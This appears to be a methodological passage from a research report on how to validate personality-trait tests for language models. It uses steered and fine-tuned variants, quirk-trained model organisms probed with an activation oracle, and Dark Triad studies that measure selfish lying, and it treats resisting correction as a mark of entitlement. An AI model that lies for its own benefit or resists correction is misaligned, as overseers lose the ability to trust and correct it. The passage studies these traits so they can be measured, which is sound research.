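With manufactured variants, the methods are ways of producing the trait instead of measuring it, and the entries are changes in score instead of correlations. The table gives invented score changes for three possible entitlement tests, each scored on a five-point scale.

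| Variant | Valid test | Detector of steering | Detector of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitlement by steering | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Entitlement by fine-tuning | +1.0 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Verbosity by steering | +0.1 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Verbosity by fine-tuning | 0.0 | +0.1 | +1.1 |

A researcher with only the first variant could not have told the three tests apart. The variant fine-tuned for entitlement shows which test merely detects steering, and the verbose variants show which merely detects length.

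Real tests will often respond to both the trait and the technique. Suppose the four changes were 1.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, in the same order. The entitled variants rose by 1.2 on average and the verbose ones by 0.4, so the trait accounts for a difference of 0.8. The steered variants rose by 1.0 on average and the fine-tuned ones by 0.6, so the technique accounts for a difference of 0.4. The test responds to entitlement, but a researcher who validated it only on variants steered toward entitlement would have seen a rise of 1.4 and overestimated that response.

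The design works because steering and fine-tuning have partly different side effects. Steering injects a vector that the model may detect, while fine-tuning can overfit the model to a training format. Shared side effects can still mislead. Both techniques can bring out a generally unpleasant persona, which a verbosity control would not reveal, so the design also needs a control trait such as hostility. The steering prompts and training data should also be written separately. If both came from one model's description of entitlement, any flaw in that description would affect both the steered and the fine-tuned models.

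### Sixty-one models with matched behaviour

Two techniques can also give different results because one produced more of the trait. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed most of the difference in trait strength before comparing training recipes. They trained 61 variants of two models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it. Each variant had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts.

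The team used seven recipes to train quirks into models. Six added a quirk to a finished model by preference training, supervised training on conversations, or supervised training on documents such as news articles, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh inserted the quirk into the data for one of OLMo's original training stages, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

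To match the variants, the team used a judge model to measure how often each one showed the quirk on prompts meant to trigger it. They then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the recipes' rates matched. On 435 new prompts, nearly all the variants in the main analysis were within six percentage points of the seventh recipe's rate. For the Italian-food quirk in OLMo, the rates ranged from 9.2 to 14.5 per cent. The team also gave every variant 1,000 unrelated prompts, and the trained ones in the main results showed the quirk in at most 1 per cent of their answers.

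Even so, the variants differed greatly in how easily researchers could find the quirk by examining the model's internals. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk with an average accuracy of 41.1 per cent in the trained variants, but only 10.8 per cent in those from the seventh recipe. When the team trained new models on the quirky models' answers, accuracy averaged 16.3 per cent, although the new models showed the quirks about as often. Replacing the submarine training data with newly generated examples also changed the results. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference, though the team tested this only for the cake quirk. No ranking of the recipes held across quirks and models.

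Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the oracle, accuracy fell in two, rose in two and stayed about the same in four. Researchers therefore cannot rely on mixing to produce the weakening that Minder and colleagues found.

Matching the rates did not guarantee that the models behaved alike either. The OLMo variants that learned about submarines from documents had suitable rates on the trigger prompts, but a language model could often guess their quirk from their ordinary answers, so Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

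They also set aside the prompted variants because these showed their quirks in up to 12.5 per cent of answers to unrelated prompts, even after the team had revised the instructions. That reason applies only partly to traits, because entitlement is supposed to appear in many situations, whereas a taste for Italian food should stay out of answers about tax. A variant prompted to be entitled would still have a similar fault if it demanded credit for answering a trivial question, such as what time it is in Tokyo.

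The study tested tools that read a model's internals, so its results apply most directly to probes. Results from questionnaires and conversations may depend less on how a variant was made. Researchers can still use the matching procedure for any trait test. If blind raters find two variants equally entitled but the test gives them very different scores, either the test is responding to something about how the variants were made or the raters are missing part of the trait.

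### Steered and fine-tuned dark variants

The two Dark Triad studies provide an unplanned comparison of this kind. Both used the Short Dark Triad, moral dilemmas and an advice game, and Berg and Lulla steered a Llama model that was also one of the seven models Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned. The table compares the stronger steering dose with the variants trained on all three traits.

| Measure | Change under steering | Change under fine-tuning |
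|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1–5) | +0.56 | +1.26 |
| Narcissism (1–5) | +0.36 | +1.11 |
| Psychopathy (1–5) | +1.35 | +1.41 |
| Harm endorsed for a small benefit (percentage points) | +28 | +22 |
| Harm endorsed for a large benefit (percentage points) | +30 | +22 |
| Selfish lies (out of 3) | 0 | +0.41 |

Steering and fine-tuning agree on everything except lying and cognitive empathy. Steering lowered cognitive empathy by 0.42, but training on narcissism alone raised it by 0.54. Their agreement on the dilemmas is weaker evidence than it seems, because steering in the opposite direction also raised endorsement of harm.

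The result for lying is not good evidence that the game responds to fine-tuning rather than to deceptiveness, because steering and fine-tuning were far from equivalent manipulations. None of the three steered features had a label about lying, while the fine-tuning data included opinions on whether lying is excusable. The fine-tuning figures are averages over seven models and may not describe Llama. The lack of change under steering may also reflect a fault in the game, since even the manipulator prompt had no effect there.

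Guessing is not a good explanation for the rise in lies. The variants trained on all three traits told 1.44 selfish lies out of 3, compared with 1.03 for the unmodified models, and random answers would average 1.5. To reach 1.44 by guessing, the variants would need to guess on about 87 per cent of those questions. But their honest choices fell only from 2.41 to 2.31, which allows for guessing on about 11 per cent (own calculation). Guessing could therefore explain the rise only if they guessed far more often on one kind of question than the other.

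To resolve the disagreement, researchers would have to steer and fine-tune the same Llama model, using steering features and training data that either both concern lying or both exclude it. They would also need a game in which a model told to lie gives different advice from one told to be honest.

### A design for one entitlement test

Suppose the test is a questionnaire of 24 agree-disagree statements, half of them reverse-keyed, with an average score from 1 to 5. The researcher chooses three open-weight models from different developers and makes 30 versions of each:

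- 24 trait variants, high and low in entitlement, hostility and verbosity, each made by steering and by fine-tuning from two separately written sets of material
- four shams, two for each technique
- one variant told in a prompt to be entitled
- the unmodified model

The prompted variant tests whether the questionnaire scores can change at all. If a model told to be entitled scores no higher than the unmodified model, the wording or scoring needs fixing before the rest of the study.

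Blind raters then score the entitled variants on separate tasks, such as dividing credit and handing work over to a replacement. The researcher adjusts the steering coefficient and the length of training until the steered and fine-tuned high variants act entitled at rates within six percentage points of each other. The researcher also replaces any variant that has lost too much coherence. These steps are finished before anyone sees a questionnaire score.

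The predictions also come first. The thresholds here are only examples, and a pilot on other models would help to set them.

| Comparison of questionnaire scores | Prediction for a valid test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| High and low entitlement, for each technique | At least 0.5 apart | Less than 0.5 apart for either technique |
| Sham and unmodified model | Within 0.2 | More than 0.2 apart |
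| High and low verbosity | Within 0.2 | More than 0.2 apart |
| High and low hostility | Less than half the difference for entitlement | Half the difference or more |
| Steered and fine-tuned high entitlement, at matched rates | Within 0.3 | More than 0.3 apart |

A prediction succeeds only if the whole confidence interval lies on the predicted side of the threshold, and it fails only if the whole interval lies on the other side. If the interval includes the threshold, the result is undecided and the researcher needs to test more variants. If the unmodified model already scores near the bottom of the entitlement scale, the researcher should compare the high variants with it and lower the 0.5 threshold before the study starts.

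Suppose, again with invented figures, that a valid test had a 95 per cent chance of meeting each prediction and a detector had a 50 per cent chance. If the predictions were independent, a valid test would meet all five 77 per cent of the time and a detector 3 per cent of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, meeting all five would raise the probability that the test is valid to 96 per cent. In practice the predictions overlap, and a test of general hostility could meet all of them except the fourth.

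The researcher should look at which predictions failed as well as how many. If the shams raise the score, it may reflect a tendency to agree with items or damage to the model, and comparing the ordinary items with the reverse-keyed ones would help show which. If the score rises only in the steered variants, although raters found the fine-tuned ones equally entitled, the earlier evidence from steering loses most of its value. If hostility raises the score as much as entitlement does, the questionnaire may still be useful as a measure of general antagonism, but the researcher should stop calling it a test of entitlement.

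## What the size of the separation says about ordinary models

Even if a questionnaire met every prediction in that design, it would have been tested only on models that researchers had altered or chosen for the study. Developers and users mostly want to score ordinary models, meaning released ones that nobody has deliberately made more or less entitled. The size of the gap between high and low variants depends on what the researchers counted as a group and how different they made the variants, so a wide gap does not by itself show that the test will work on ordinary models.

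### Five runs of one model

The groups in the Geneva clinic consisted of different patients, but Berg and Lulla gave a single Llama model the Short Dark Triad five times at each steering dose. The clinical equivalent would be to test one narcissistic patient and one other patient five times each. The model's scores vary between runs because its output is partly random, so their spread measures sampling noise rather than how much models differ from each other.

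Cohen's d, a common measure of the gap between two groups, divides the gap by the spread within them:

d = difference between the averages / s, where s = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2).

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups. The table applies the formula to total scores from the steering study and from the fine-tuning study by Lulla and colleagues, who reported the figures for their low variants.

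| | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Unsteered and stronger dose | Unmodified and low variants |
| Average scores (1–5) | 2.56 and 3.31 | 2.73 and 1.89 |
| Standard deviations | 0.02 and 0.10 | 0.29 and 0.42 |
| Original models | 1 | 7 |
| Size of the shift | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| d | about 10 | about 2.3 (own calculation) |

Steering moved the score slightly less than fine-tuning did, but its d was more than four times as large because s was 0.07 for steering and 0.36 for fine-tuning. If s were 0.36 for both, d would be 2.1 for steering and 2.3 for fine-tuning. If the reported 2.73 is for Machiavellianism alone, as seems likely, d for fine-tuning falls to about 1.7.

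Berg and Lulla's other results show that d can be a poor measure of the size of a change. Their weaker dose raised the total by only 0.16, about a fifth as much as the stronger one, yet d was 7.69 because the scores hardly varied between runs. Telling the model to be Machiavellian gave a d of 109. For cognitive empathy, the weaker dose lowered the score from 3.92 to 3.67, and both standard deviations were 0.00 to two decimal places. If the runs were identical, the formula for d would divide this quarter-point drop by zero, and the effect would count as infinitely large.

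Researchers can also increase d by lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Berg and Lulla used 0.5 for their main experiments, while Lulla and colleagues used 1. Neither choice affects how much narcissism varies among the seven or eight models a developer might be comparing.

### Counting models instead of runs

The fine-tuning study has a more useful spread because it includes differences between seven models. But its 0.42 also includes differences between the four kinds of low variant and between runs. A multilevel analysis can separate these sources. For one kind of variant, it describes each score as

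score = μ + uⱼ + (β + bⱼ) × altered + noise.

"Altered" is 0 for an unmodified model and 1 for a variant. μ is the average score of the unmodified models, and uⱼ is the difference between model j's unmodified score and that average. β is the average effect of the manipulation, and bⱼ is the difference between its effect on model j and that average effect. The noise is the variation between runs.

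With J models and n runs of each version, the standard error of the average effect is

√((τ² + 2σ² / n) / J),

where τ is the standard deviation of the effect between models and σ is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose τ is 0.4 and σ is 0.1. One model with five runs of each version gives a standard error of 0.405, and raising the number of runs to 500 reduces it only to 0.400. Seven models with five runs each bring it down to 0.15 (own calculation).

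In the steering study J is 1, so researchers cannot estimate τ. The study gives good evidence that this steered Llama answers differently from the unsteered one, but it cannot show how much steering would change another model's answers.

Lulla and colleagues could estimate τ, but their significance tests treated runs as independent members of the groups. The test of the total score has 357 residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information available for estimating noise. Seven models in nine conditions provide only 63 averages, and analyzing those averages while allowing for each model's starting score would leave 48 degrees of freedom. Even 48 is on the high side, because four of the seven models came from OpenAI and two from Google, and related models may respond alike.

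After psychopathy training, the seven models' psychopathy scores had a standard deviation of 1.27, which is large on a scale from 1 to 5. Some models may have barely changed while others moved close to the top, even though they had the same training data. Training settings also differed between the companies' services, and the team made only one variant of each kind from each model. Researchers would need to repeat the training several times on each model to separate its susceptibility from chance variation between training runs.

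### Why extreme groups exaggerate accuracy

Adding more models would make the estimated gap more precise, but the gap would still depend on how extreme the variants were. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem when they compare only people with very high and very low scores. In 1900 Alfred Binet gave mental tests to the five children judged most intelligent and the six judged least intelligent in a class of 32. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) argue in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* that such designs can detect a relationship efficiently but misrepresent its strength.

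Leaving out the middle of the trait range does not bias the raw slope, so an extra point of the trait still adds the same amount to the score (Preacher, 2015). It does inflate correlations and other standardised measures, because the trait varies more in the selected groups while the noise stays the same. A test that correlates at 0.50 with a trait in the whole population correlates at about 0.62 when researchers keep only the top and bottom quarters, and at about 0.77 with only the top and bottom twentieths (own calculation, assuming normal distributions).

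Reliability rises for the same reason. Preacher and colleagues give the example of a 15-item personality scale with a reliability of 0.81 in the whole population, 0.88 in the top and bottom quarters combined, and only 0.35 within either quarter. The scale could easily separate the two quarters but was poor at ranking people within either one.

Preacher and colleagues extend the warning to experiments that compare two extreme levels of something, such as no distraction and high distraction. Comparing manufactured variants is one such experiment. These variants may be more misleading than extreme groups of people, who come from the population of interest, because a heavily steered model can be more entitled than any released model.

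In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) measured how much such choices matter in medicine. They examined 184 studies of 218 tests and compared designs by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. They concluded that studies with flawed designs may overestimate accuracy, particularly if their patients are unrepresentative.

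Comparing severe cases with healthy people can greatly inflate a diagnostic test's measured accuracy, because severe cases are easier to detect and healthy people seldom have other conditions that could cause a false alarm. The size of the inflation is uncertain. In a later set of 487 studies, those with this design had diagnostic odds ratios 4.9 times as high, but there were only five of them and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. High and low variants of a language model resemble the severe cases and the healthy controls, so comparing them may inflate the measured accuracy of a trait test too, although nobody has measured this.

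### Perfect separation with a poor ranking

Suppose a model's score on an entitlement questionnaire is its true entitlement plus or minus up to 0.3 points from a response habit. If true entitlement is 4.0 in the high variants and 1.4 in the low variants, every high variant scores at least 3.7 and every low variant at most 1.7, so the questionnaire separates them perfectly. The table gives invented figures for five ordinary models.

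| Ordinary model | True entitlement | Response habit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +0.3 | 2.3 |
| B | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| C | 2.2 | +0.3 | 2.5 |
| D | 2.3 | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| E | 2.4 | −0.2 | 2.2 |

Model A is the least entitled but has the second-highest score, and Model E is the most entitled but has the third-highest. The rank correlation between entitlement and score is −0.10. The response habit is no larger in these models than in the variants, but it matters more because the ordinary models differ by only 0.4 points in entitlement, while the high and low variants differ by 2.6.

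Five models are too few for a stable correlation. In a large sample with the same spreads, and with habits unrelated to entitlement, the correlation between entitlement and score would be about 0.52, compared with 0.98 among the variants. Researchers can convert one figure into the other with a correction that the statistician Karl Pearson published in 1903:

r in ordinary models = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

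Here r is the correlation among the variants, and u is the trait's standard deviation in ordinary models divided by its standard deviation in the variants. In the example, u is 0.14 / 1.3, or about 0.11. Preacher and colleagues had not seen anyone apply the correction in recent studies of extreme groups. The correction has further problems for manufactured variants, because researchers seldom know how much ordinary models differ in the trait and because the formula assumes that the manipulation affects scores only through the trait.

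The habit in the example would account for about 73 per cent of the variation between ordinary models. That figure is plausible, since Meyer and colleagues estimated that response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent in the models they tested.

### Cut-offs, error rates and middle scores

Any cut-off between 1.7 and 3.7 would classify the variants in the example without error, so they can't be used to choose among those cut-offs. But a cut-off of 1.8 would label all five ordinary models entitled, while one of 2.6 would label none of them entitled.

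Error rates do not carry over to ordinary models either. A questionnaire that classifies every strongly altered variant correctly may misclassify many ordinary models close to the cut-off. Even if the error rates stayed the same, they would not be enough to tell how far to trust a positive result. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, explains that researchers who recruit people with and without a disease separately cannot learn how likely a person is to have it, before or after the test.

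Suppose a questionnaire flags 95 per cent of entitled models and 5 per cent of the others. In a study with equal numbers of entitled and non-entitled variants, 95 per cent of the flagged models would be entitled. If one in 20 ordinary models is entitled, only half of the flagged models would be entitled (own calculation).

A middle score is the hardest to interpret. If high-entitlement variants average 4 and low-entitlement variants average 2, a model that scores 3 is not necessarily normal or halfway between them in entitlement. Scores may stay flat at low levels of the trait and then climb steeply, and comparing only the two extremes would not reveal this.

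Berg and Lulla found something similar with individual items. When they steered all three features together, the model's ratings rose from 2 to 3.6 for willingness to let a useful misunderstanding stand and from 2 to 3.4 for willingness to retaliate for an insult. When they steered one feature at a time, both ratings stayed near 2. The items could therefore help to separate a strongly steered variant from the original but be almost useless for measuring models with a little of the trait.

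### Weak doses and training checkpoints

Researchers can make the variants more like ordinary models by using weaker doses. The unmodified models in Lulla and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of about 0.29, though that figure may cover only Machiavellianism. Relative to that spread, Berg and Lulla's stronger dose moved the total by 2.6 standard deviations and their weaker dose by about half a standard deviation. The weaker dose's effect is therefore closer in size to a difference between two released models.

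To choose doses for entitlement, a researcher could have blind raters score ordinary models and weak variants on the same tasks, such as dividing credit. The researcher would then keep the variants rated within the range of the ordinary models and check whether questionnaire scores order them the same way as the ratings.

The weak variants need to come from several original models. Copies of one model probably share most of its response habits, so a questionnaire could order the copies correctly and still rank different models badly. A harder check would compare a slightly more entitled copy of model A with a slightly less entitled copy of model B.

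For some traits, steering may not produce enough gradation. Zeng and colleagues studied nine traits about carrying out tasks that both of their models already showed strongly. At the largest dose, these traits rose by an average of only 3.8 points out of 100 in one model and 2.4 in the other. If a model already promotes itself a great deal, researchers may have to create weaker levels of the trait by reducing it.

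Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, could provide more natural differences in entitlement, because any change between them is a by-product of ordinary training. But later checkpoints are usually more capable, so a test that measures ability could appear to track the trait. To separate the two, raters would have to find some checkpoints where entitlement rises and others where it falls, and questionnaire scores would have to rise and fall with it.

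### Released models and behaviour in use

The most direct evidence would come from having people rate released models blind and correlating their ratings with the questionnaire scores. In the study of 25 models' self-reports, questionnaire scores barely correlated with such ratings. A questionnaire could have the same problem even if it separates manufactured variants.

Estimating a correlation across models precisely requires a large sample. With 25 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.75. With 49, the interval is from 0.25 to 0.68 (own calculation). Models from one developer are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

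Scores should also predict how models behave with their users. For entitlement, researchers could count how often in ordinary conversations a model resists a correction or claims credit for a user's work. They would need to compare models on similar requests and system prompts, because a model used mainly for coding has different opportunities to act entitled from one used for advice.

Comparing ordinary models takes many conversations when the behaviour is rare. If one model acts entitled in 1 per cent of conversations and another in 1.5 per cent, researchers would need about 7,700 conversations with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (own calculation). That is feasible for a developer using its own logs, but harder for an outside group.

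### From five variants to 49 released models

Huang and colleagues tested their emotional-support scales on five prompted variants and then scored 49 released models from eight families. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on prompted quirks and then used it to score released models. In both studies, success with the variants was part of the reason for trusting the later scores.

The variants were much further apart than the released models. For holding back advice, Huang and colleagues' ideal supporter scored 7.3 points higher than the adviser that always gave a numbered list. They reported that leading released models ranged from 7.56 to 9.10, a spread of about 1.5 points. A scale that can detect a 7.3-point difference may not be precise enough to rank models within a 1.5-point range.

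In their data, the noise was 0.095 points when the same judge model scored a conversation twice and 1.439 points between different judge models. The second figure is about 15 times the first and nearly as large as the whole range among the leading models. Averaging over many conversations removes some of the disagreement between judges, but not a judge's consistent bias toward one model's style. Repeating the test with the same judge would therefore make the results look more precise than they are, as repeated runs of one steered model do.

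The scale did pick up one large change between released models. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for holding back advice fell by 2.44 points, while the average over all nine scales fell by 0.32. In a separate count, GPT-5 offered unsolicited advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1, which supports this result. This is better evidence for the scale than the variants provide, since nobody had instructed either model to give more or less advice.

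The evidence that the scale detects smaller differences between models is weaker. Across 50 models, its scores correlated at −0.34 with the rate of unsolicited advice, which is the expected direction. If the models were independent, the confidence interval would run from about −0.57 to −0.07 (own calculation). The rate of advice also doesn't measure whether users wanted it.

Huang and colleagues also compared the judges' overall scores with participants' own ratings of 64 support conversations between people. The rank correlation was about 0.40, but a measure that handles tied ratings better gave only 0.15. Those conversations involved no language models, so even close agreement would not have confirmed the ranking of the 49 models. To check that ranking, people would have to talk to many of the models without knowing which was which and rate how well each held back advice.
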